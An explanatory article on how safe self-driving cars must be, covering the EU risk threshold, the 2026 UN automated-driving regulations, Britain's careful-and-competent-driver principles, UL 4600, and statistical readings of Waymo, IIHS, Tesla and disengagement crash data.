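Anyone can check these requirements without knowing the car's death rate, and a car that fails one can't make up for it with a good average. But the requirements cover only situations that somebody wrote down. The threshold covers the rest, including collisions that no car could avoid and situations where the system performs badly but no requirement applies.

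### Careful drivers

Under the regulation, manufacturers are to consider the performance of competent and careful drivers where data exist. But Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge in the guidance that the footnote's figure of 10⁻⁷ does not take this performance into account. It comes from aggregate accident data, which don't separate careful drivers from everyone else. The problem is worst for fatal crashes, because the people involved in them, whether or not they were at fault, don't represent the average careful driver.

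Suppose that drunk, distracted and speeding drivers account for 5% of driving hours but half of all deaths. The other drivers then cause 50% of the deaths in 95% of the hours, so their death rate is about 53% of the average. If the average is one death in 10 million hours, the careful drivers' rate is one in 19 million. A manufacturer would then need 57 million hours without a death to show that its car matched the careful drivers, compared with 30 million to show that it matched the average.

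Ciuffo and colleagues say that a manufacturer could choose a more ambitious threshold to compensate, and that it may be good practice to make the criterion stricter over time. They add that the public may be less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles than by conventional ones. But a stricter threshold is not compulsory, and a robotaxi that only just met the 10⁻⁷ figure might be safer than the average EU driver but more dangerous than a careful one.

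### Can the remaining risks be added up?

The guidance seems inconsistent about how to calculate the total. Ciuffo and colleagues describe combining the residual risks of all the remaining scenarios into a "global residual risk" and comparing it with the threshold, but they also warn, as mentioned earlier, against simply adding residual risks.

The two statements are compatible if the objection is to adding carelessly. Average death rates do add up, even when the dangers are related, provided that each death counts once and each rate has the right weight:

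total = sum of (share of driving time in a condition × deaths per hour in that condition)

The weights are difficult to set. In the earlier example, raising snow's share of the driving from 1% to 10% took the robotaxi from within the limit to about two and a half times over it. Manufacturers seldom have good data on how common such conditions are in a particular ODD. One method in the guidance simulates many variations of each scenario and weights the results by how often the scenario occurs in real traffic. Another replays complete records of earlier test drives with the new software. This preserves the natural mix of situations but includes only those that the earlier cars encountered.

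Adding upper limits instead of estimates causes the opposite problem. If tests without failures show that each of ten dangers accounts for at most a tenth of the permitted risk, the limits add up to the full amount, even though the true total is probably much lower. A manufacturer could therefore reject an acceptable car or do far more testing than necessary.

The sum also leaves out dangers that nobody has identified. Putze and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities for every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. They prove that the sum is an upper bound on the probability of harm, assuming that all harm comes from known combinations. If the robotaxi's known dangers add up to 90% of the acceptable risk, the unknown ones must add up to no more than the remaining 10%, and the list of known dangers can't be used to calculate whether they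 do. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the amount of real-world driving, including simulation and scenario tests, and concluded that none could fully replace it.

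## What do regulators require when they set no number?

The European figure of one death in 10 million hours is only a suggestion, but manufacturers and authorities can calculate with it. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first worldwide rules on automated driving. The two texts instead require an automated driving system (ADS) to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's reading of the draft, the rules emphasise the safety case and prescribe no single performance metric.

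UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which member countries recognise one another's type-approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members, including the United States, write the agreed rules into their own law.

The United Nations (2026) sent member countries formal notice of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. The regulation takes effect six months later, about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. Press reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month", while CLEPA, the European parts suppliers' association, expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

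The global technical regulation has no such date. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, explains that the WP.29 vote establishes the regulation and that each member country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides against it only has to explain why in writing, so the text binds no manufacturer until a country makes it law.

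### What the rules say about failures

A manufacturer must have a *safety management system*, which is its procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and controlling design changes. Auditors must examine this system. Investigators of the Tempe crash listed Uber's weak procedures of this kind among the contributing factors. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, test its cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, record data in the vehicle, and report on how the cars perform after launch.

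The draft global technical regulation that NHTSA published for comment in January 2026 covers ordinary driving, critical situations and failures. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, notes that the automated driving system must also manage the limits of its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in) and, where necessary, bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which will often mean stopping.

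Some of the draft's clauses are blunt. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes one: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". Another requires the ADS to comply with traffic rules. A third requires the car to remain stationary after a crash unless a "road safety agent" directs it to move. That clause addresses the failure in San Francisco, where Cruise's robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it. The Alliance objects that in many parts of the United States nobody with that authority will arrive soon. A car that waits for them in a motorway lane is also a hazard.

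These clauses amount to a short list of failure modes without rates. If anyone supplies the rates, it has to be the manufacturer, in its safety case.

The draft is more specific about which events a manufacturer must report. They include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a vehicle to be towed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers both thresholds too broad, because someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and a minor knock that breaks a sensor can leave an automated car undrivable. Consumer Reports wants more information, including the miles that each company's cars drove with the ADS engaged.

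The authors of the rules knew that they were leaving a lot open. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The remark is in the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. (GlobalAutoRegs is a website that collects documents on vehicle rule-making.)

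Some gaps look less deliberate. A British paper of 30 September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions match no requirement. An authority could know what a car must do but have no rule for checking that it does. Days later, Japan noted that it is hard to see how an end-to-end system reaches a decision, to reproduce what it did, or to trace the cause of an accident. The same problems would make it hard for a manufacturer to fill in the "cause" field of a failure-mode entry.

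### Is a "competent and careful driver" any clearer than "reliable"?

On its own, the phrase has much the same defect as "99.99% reliable", because it doesn't specify which mistakes count or how many of them a careful driver makes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that it "lacks objective measurement criteria", with no defined baseline and no method for showing that a car matches it. Consumer Reports makes nearly the same complaint, although the two organisations usually want different things from a regulator.

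The phrase does rule something out, though, because a car that only just beats the average driver would not meet it.

British officials tried to make the concept more specific. Under their proposal of 31 May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept, taking account of national differences. The manufacturer might compare its car with a reference driver, or with a list of behaviours expected of careful drivers. A later version, summarised in the same document, adds that manufacturers may combine approaches and that no single approach is presumed better.

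The choice can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres in front of a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h, and the robotaxi hits her at low speed. The company compares it with a simulated careful driver who brakes at 7 m/s². If *v* is the speed in metres per second, *ρ* the reaction time and *b* the braking rate, the driver needs this much road to stop:

stopping distance = vρ + v² / 2b

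If the simulated driver reacts in 0.7 seconds, it needs 9.7 + 13.8 = 23.5 metres to stop. It stops in time, so the robotaxi did worse. If the simulated driver takes one second to react, it needs 27.7 metres and hits her at about 22 km/h. The robotaxi may then have done as well as a careful driver, although it behaved the same way in both comparisons.

A driving examiner might instead ask why the car was doing 50 km/h past a row of parked vans. A statistician would ignore this one encounter and compare injury rates over millions of kilometres. Each of them could claim to be applying the careful-driver standard.

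If the company has to state its approach, an authority can at least see that the verdict depends on 0.3 seconds of reaction time and ask for the evidence behind it. In that respect the phrase works like the placeholder claims in a safety case. But the choice can still be lenient after the company has explained it, and a company that picks the reaction time after seeing the test results learns very little about its car.

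The guidance is also late and fairly weak. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the working party scheduled it for discussion at WP.29 in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, a month or two after Regulation No. 185 should take effect. It is meant to explain the rules and can't add obligations to them.

Mutual recognition makes differences between authorities matter more. If one country accepts the one-second driver and another would insist on 0.7 seconds, a manufacturer can apply to the first and sell in both. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the draft's rules on the competence of approval authorities would also cover authorities that receive another country's approval. The British representative answered that they would cover only the authority granting it. The system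 therefore depends heavily on how well that one authority examines the safety case.

### Britain's ten principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the same standard with the words reversed, "careful and competent". It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) put a draft of the statement out for consultation from June to 9 September 2026.

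The Law Commissions, independent bodies that advise on legal reform, had earlier considered three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to set. This is good evidence for critics' claim that undefined safety terms let people agree on a sentence while meaning different things by it. Participants in British government workshops also found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it meant better than average.

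The workshop participants described careful driving more readily as behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and slowing down in bad conditions, than as an accident rate. The ten draft principles describe behaviours too. Among other things, a self-driving vehicle should follow traffic law, keep control at all times, respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and interact safely with the emergency services. Dutch officials are considering a stricter model for automated lane-keeping systems, in which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

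The Department for Transport considered a numerical standard, such as requiring vehicles to have a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and gave several reasons for leaving it out. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Accident risk varies between types of road, police collision records are incomplete, and some forces have had problems with their data. Above all, a collision rate is known only after the cars are on the road, which is too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

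These reasons are sound, but they don't show that behaviour is a good substitute. The department reasons that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers. A driving test for humans relies on a similar inference. If a candidate drives for 40 minutes without a dangerous mistake, the 3/*T* bound shows only that she makes fewer than 4.5 such mistakes an hour. Examiners can still trust the result because they know a lot about people. Somebody who notices a pedestrian beside a van will almost certainly notice one beside an articulated bus. An ADS might not generalise in this way, as the robotaxi that ignored the back half of such a bus illustrates, so its driving test has to cover far more situations to justify the same trust.

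The department can draw evidence for authorisation from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and does not rely on a single drive. A separate approval process examines the vehicle's technical safety. After launch, the government must assess the fleet's performance and publish a report every year. The tenth principle also improves any comparison with human drivers, because the data should come from similar places and circumstances and cover British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

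### Voluntary standards and the American position

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products from the American organisation UL, goes further in leaving the safety level open. It was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023, and Koopman was one of its main authors. A company that follows it writes a safety case, has independent assessors examine it, and monitors indicators that would show if the argument were failing in use. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the company must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for how safely the vehicle must drive, so it is much more demanding about failure modes than about the total risk.

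American law makes it hard to adopt a driving standard described only in words. Federal vehicle safety standards have to be objective and measurable, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need to be able to tell whether they comply. The statutory definition of vehicle safety includes the phrase "unreasonable risk", but according to Consumer Reports the phrase matters mainly in investigations of defects and noncompliance, which happen once vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports fears that a safety case under this system would become an "unreviewed self-attestation" and wants an independent party to assess it before launch.

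In 2026, NHTSA has mostly adjusted existing rules. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) deals with exemptions for vehicles in commercial service. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency proposed adapting the brake standard to cars without pedals and withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme on the safety, transparency and evaluation of automated vehicles. NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and driving competence. It opened this work for comment on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep it open for a year.

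| Rules | Level of safety | Who checks before launch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Competent and careful human driver | An approval authority | Due to take effect about 30 January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Competent and careful human driver | Depends on national law | Established in June 2026, binding only where a country adopts it |
| Great Britain | Careful and competent human driver | The government | Act passed in 2024, principles in draft |
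| UL 4600 | The company proposes and defends its own | Independent assessors | Voluntary |
| United States, federal | No unreasonable risk | The manufacturer certifies itself | Voluntary guidance under revision |

The same sentence about careful drivers is therefore stronger evidence in some countries than in others. It resembles the audited claim in the earlier Bayesian example if an authority has examined the case behind it and could have refused approval, but it is closer to the vague claim if a manufacturer wrote it and nobody checked.

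### Would a number be better?

A number can also mislead, and companies can exploit a crude one. Suppose human drivers have 4 collisions per million miles in city centres and 1 in the suburbs, while an ADS has 5 and 1.5, making it worse in both. If people drive half their miles in each, they average 2.5 collisions per million miles. If a company's cars drive 90% of their miles in the suburbs, they average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. The company could truthfully advertise 26% fewer collisions per mile than human drivers.

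The remedy for that trick is to define the number so that it compares the same kinds of road, as the tenth British principle would require. Standards described in words are open to similar tricks, as the choice between 0.7 seconds and one second showed. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to define standards precisely, whether or not they include an accident rate.

The stronger defence of the UN approach is that it is too early for a compulsory figure, because nobody could show before launch that a car met it. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that it is also too early for the careful-driver standard, because researchers are still working out how to measure a careful human driver and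 writing the phrase into law now could add ambiguity.

It suggests objective measures based on particular driving scenarios, which would make the rules clearer. But it also suggests replacing the ban on causing collisions with a requirement to avoid unreasonable risk, which is harder to check. The carmakers have a reason, because sensors get blocked, other road users behave unpredictably, and no car can stop instantly. Even so, a car that hits a stationary lorry in clear weather has plainly broken a rule against causing collisions, while its maker could argue for years about whether the risk was unreasonable.

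### When fewer deaths are not enough

Koopman and Widen would not call a self-driving car safe enough just because regulators could prove that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. They treat such a positive risk balance as one criterion among several. The car should also not transfer risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently, and its maker should follow the industry's safety standards, meet regulators' more detailed limits on risk, and address ethics and equity.

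In an invented example, human drivers would have killed 70 people in vehicles and 30 pedestrians over some distance, while an automated fleet kills 20 people in vehicles and 40 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall by 40%, from 100 to 60, but pedestrian deaths rise by a third. The pedestrians never agreed to this shift in risk, and most of the benefit goes to people who ride in cars.

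The British draft is meant to prevent this, but its wording is inconsistent. The Department for Transport writes that better road safety should not come at the expense of any group, and the fleet fails that test. Under the principle itself, however, vehicles need only avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, so the fleet's maker could argue that ten more pedestrian deaths are proportionate to 50 fewer deaths in vehicles.

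If a person drives past a stopped school bus and hits a child, 30 years of careful driving won't excuse her negligence in court. Koopman and Widen want to hold a computer driver to a similar standard, whatever its average safety record. A limit on total deaths can't do this, because it lets a company use accidents prevented elsewhere to make up for a failure that any careful driver would avoid. The careful-driver standard can, at least in obvious cases, because people know what a careful driver does at a stopped school bus without knowing her accident rate.

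The usual reply is that delay leads to more deaths. The Department for Transport makes a narrow version of this argument. It expects that a standard above careful and competent driving would slow authorisation and postpone the safety benefits, and some respondents to its earlier call for evidence agreed. A broader version would also apply to Koopman and Widen's criteria. If human drivers would kill 100 people a year over the distance a fleet could cover, and the fleet would kill 70, then waiting two years for a fairer or more careful car would lead to 60 more deaths.

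The arithmetic is right if the fleet would kill 70 people a year, but regulators rarely know that before launch. Suppose they see a 60% chance that it would kill 70 people a year and a 40% chance that it would kill 150. The expected toll is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 150 = 102 deaths a year, slightly more than human drivers cause. Over two years, launching would lead to about four more expected deaths than waiting.

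If regulators noticed the bad fleet and stopped it after six months, it would kill 25 more people than human drivers would have, instead of 100 more. Launching would then save 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 25 = 26 lives on average over the two years. The argument from delay is therefore much more convincing when a regulator can detect a dangerous system quickly and has the power to take it off the road. But it is a weaker answer to Koopman and Widen than it seems, because a company can often correct a specific fault, or keep its cars away from school buses until it has, without holding back the whole fleet.

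Six months would be enough at that scale, because a good fleet would have killed about 35 people by then and a bad one about 75. With fleets a tenth of the size, the good one would have killed three or four people and the bad one seven or eight, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Regulators of small fleets therefore need earlier indicators than deaths. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN drafting group with a study of such indicators (also listed by GlobalAutoRegs). The study used recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Because crashes are so rare, most of the driving such a measure flags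 would still end safely, but a rise in flagged events after a software update could alert a regulator before anyone died.

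## What do the published driving records show?

Small fleets drive too few miles to show much about deaths or serious injuries. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven enough to draw conclusions about serious injuries, though not yet about deaths. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

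Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites federal records in which Waymo's vehicles had 797 crashes in six months, while Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Both figures can be right, because most of the 797 crashes hurt nobody. Waymo (2026) said in June that its vehicles drove 4 million miles a week, and at that rate they had about eight crashes per million miles. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

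### What Waymo counts

The crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order. The total number of reports is a poor measure of safety, partly because the reporting rules change. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 brought the threshold for a reportable crash closer to the one for human drivers, according to Waymo's release notes (Waymo, 2025). Waymo therefore sorts the crashes by outcome and compares the number in each category with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

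| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. Waymo includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to people in the Waymo, in another car or on foot. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also exclude untouched vehicles. The comparison would therefore not include a crash in which a cyclist fell while swerving around a stopped Waymo.

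Luck can't explain the low number of serious crashes in the last row. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of three or fewer when 58 were expected would be less than one in a billion billion. The estimated human crash rate would have to be at least six times too high for the true rates to be equal, even at the upper end of the confidence interval.

The evidence from single cities varies much more in strength. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes, and the chance of seeing none by luck is about one in 22,000. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, and the chance of seeing none by luck is about 15%. In its June statement, Waymo claimed statistical significance in Atlanta only for airbag and injury crashes.

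### The human benchmark

To calculate a comparable crash rate for human drivers, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. They then weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

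Crash rates vary widely by city. On the roads Waymo uses, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. A company operating in Phoenix could claim a 71% reduction by comparing its cars with human drivers in San Francisco, even if its cars crashed as often as human drivers in Phoenix.

The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A robotaxi company counts every crash its own cars are in, so its rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile. Police reports for 2022 recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles nationally, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first number as the benchmark would make a robotaxi's crash rate look about 1.7 times as high, relative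 to human drivers, as it really is.

Waymo also corrects the injury benchmark for underreporting, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Nobody knows exactly how well that estimate fits these five cities, and the published intervals don't include that uncertainty. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The other two rows aren't corrected, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

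The method first appeared in peer-reviewed papers, mostly by Waymo staff. Kusano and colleagues (2024) covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A 2025 follow-up paper covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Waymo publishes the mileage, crash identifiers and comparisons for download, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

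### Do outsiders get the same answer?

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. No journal has reviewed it yet. The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. That left 736 crashes involving several companies. They then read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

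IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) classes only 22% of the crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars as likely to have been reported. The cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

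It seems very unlikely that misjudging which crashes were reportable explains the whole difference between the Waymo and human crash rates, though a smaller bias is quite possible. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 200 reportable crashes instead of 64. The researchers thought fewer than a fifth of driverless Waymo crashes were reportable, so there must have been roughly 350 in total. To erase the difference, they would have had to wrongly dismiss nearly half of the crashes they set aside.

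The San Francisco results are further apart, at 35% for reportable crashes and 90% for injuries in Waymo's analysis. Part of the gap must come from counting different events over different years. The benchmark probably also contributes, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area and didn't give extra weight to the districts where Waymo drove most.

Insurance claims offer a third check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. The study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population. Claims depend on who is liable, so they are a narrower measure than crash counts.

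Waymo's and the IIHS's crash rates both rely on mileage that Waymo reports itself. Overstating the mileage would lower both rates, but Waymo would have to overstate it more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction in injury crashes if there were no real reduction.

Records like these can also count against a company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco for human Uber drivers, supervised test cars, and the driverless cars of Waymo and Cruise. Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate over about a million miles, while Cruise's was significantly higher over about three quarters of a million. Meanwhile, Cruise's website was promising that "Safety is what matters most", according to a June 2023 copy quoted in Koopman's *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*. Either company could have used that slogan, so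 it didn't distinguish them as the crash rates did.

### Newer cars, empty seats and easier roads

Most criticism of Waymo's figures concerns the comparison with human drivers. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls it unfair to compare a brand-new robotaxi on good roads with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Infobae cites other, unnamed critics who think the figures mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works.

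The insurance study bears on both points because it also compared Waymo with recent human-driven cars. Against those, Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims. The newer cars were roughly 15 to 20% safer than average on these figures, so the age of the car explains only a small part of the difference. Waymo adds that emergency braking halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would remove about 12% of the total.

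Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to take out of the benchmark, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo's researchers wanted a benchmark that reflected a "nominal safe driver" (*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, 2020), but the 2026 comparison includes all drivers. So the record doesn't directly test whether Waymo meets the careful-driver standard in the UN rules, though it may still do so. If careful drivers have half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate is well below theirs. Careful drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth as many as the average driver to have a lower rate than Waymo.

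Another objection is that Waymo's cars sometimes drive with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo answers this well by pointing out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injuries.

Quartz (2026) reports a stronger objection from analysts, who are concerned that the cars drive only on city streets that Waymo has mapped in advance. The benchmark accounts for this by also using city streets, but it can't show how the cars would perform elsewhere. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. Late-night driving is riskier, but the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

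### Deaths and software updates

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. Its summary counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, for a total of three. That count may be low, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time.

If none of the three was fatal, the zero-failure bound would be 3 divided by 271.3 million miles, or 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the American average for 2013. If one was fatal, the bound rises to about 1.7. The comparison is rough because the national figure covers all roads and counts deaths rather than crashed vehicles. Even on the most favourable reading, the record only just shows parity on deaths, although it shows a large improvement on serious injuries.

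Waymo has tried to narrow this gap by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths that human drivers cause. But the simulations only covered crashes that people had already had, so they couldn't reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that only software would make.

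Koopman warns that software updates can make a past driving record misleading. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions. It says that dividing them by version would leave too few miles in each group, and that recent miles make up most of the total anyway.

Waymo's successive reports allow a rough check of its newest software. From April through June 2026, the cars drove about 50 million miles. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives about 28 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 160. If Waymo didn't revise its method between reports, the newest software was doing about as well as the old. The figures are too heavily rounded for a more exact comparison, and the cars may have run several versions of the software in those three months.

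A large fleet makes some bad updates easy to notice. Waymo has about three injury crashes in a week of 4 million miles, and human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. An update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would be noticeable within a week or two. An update that doubled Waymo's current rate to six crashes a week could take a month or more to distinguish from bad luck. An update that added one death per 100 million miles would take about six months, on average, to cause its first additional death.

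### What Tesla's figures measure

For years, Tesla has published how far its customers drive between crashes while using its driver-assistance software, alongside a figure for American drivers in general. The software can steer, brake and accelerate, but the customer has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the record reflects how the customer and the software perform together.

Suppose the software alone would crash once every 50,000 miles, and an attentive driver prevents 99% of those crashes. Together they would crash once every 5 million miles, which sounds excellent, but the software would crash 100 times as often without the driver. Supervision also brings problems. The IIHS notes that watching is monotonous and that many drivers trust the system too much.

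Tesla's quarterly reports counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, including those in which the software had switched off up to five seconds before impact. This definition is clear and doesn't depend on anybody calling the police. Critics have objected to comparing this count with a national average based on police reports, which includes crashes too minor to set off an airbag. American vehicles are in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, but on the streets in Waymo's benchmark, an airbag deploys in a driver's own car about once per million miles. Counting one fleet's crashes by airbags and the other's by police reports could make the first look three times safer even if both drove identically.

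Customers have also used the software heavily on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile. A fairer comparison would use cars of similar age on similar roads and count the same type of event for both groups.

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car who could intervene. The IIHS study stops at the end of 2024, so it doesn't cover this service. Companies have to report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and the IIHS wrote in July 2026 that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Without the mileage, nobody outside a company can calculate its crash rate. In its federal reports in 2025, Tesla also withheld the crash narratives as confidential business information. Teoh and colleagues needed such narratives to separate real crashes from scrapes. The public record therefore offers very little evidence on whether Tesla's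 robotaxis are safe or dangerous.

### Why handovers are a poor measure

Before driverless services existed, journalists often ranked companies by *disengagements*, the times when a test car's software handed control to the human on board or the human took it. California has required companies to report a disengagement if the technology failed or if safe operation required the driver to take over. Each company has to decide whether safe operation required a takeover.

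Suppose two companies test identical cars over the same 100,000 miles, and each company's car would cause one crash if no driver ever took over. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and reports 100 disengagements, 99 of which prevented no crash. The second tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely, and reports five. The second company looks 20 times better, although its car is no safer and its testing is probably more dangerous.

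A company can also score better on this measure by driving easier routes, and if it expects to be ranked by the measure, it has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening. The measure can't be used once the car has no driver, which is when the public most needs to know how safe the car is.

Handovers can still be used to estimate harm. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board, simulates what would have happened without the takeovers and adds the resulting collisions to the real ones. The estimate depends on how realistically the simulated drivers and pedestrians react. Teoh and colleagues dealt with the same problem in actual crashes by including those in which a human had switched the automation off at the last moment to try to avoid a collision.

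### Defined harms in place of listed failures

Waymo's public comparison is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, even though it doesn't list failure modes. A reader can't learn from it how often the cameras miss a pedestrian or how the car handles a hidden cyclist. But it defines the harms, gives the miles driven and compares the cars with human drivers in a way outsiders can check, and a dangerous fleet would be very unlikely to produce the same numbers.

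A detailed record of harms can even help identify failure modes. Compared with what would be expected of human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. These rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected of human drivers. A larger share doesn't mean a higher rate because, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* explains, when one type of crash falls faster than the total, the others make up more of the remainder. But Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind only 40% less often.

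When a robotaxi is hit from behind, the law usually blames the other driver. Koopman thinks the test should be whether the robotaxi could reasonably have avoided the crash, not who was to blame. The logs would be worth checking for needless braking.

The record is much weaker evidence about behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anybody. If a Waymo passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, those miles are still counted as injury-free, and a car that blocks a fire engine may not collide with anything. Infobae reports Koopman's complaint that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down such incidents. To cover them, the company needs to name each type of failure and count how often it happens, whether or not anyone is injured.

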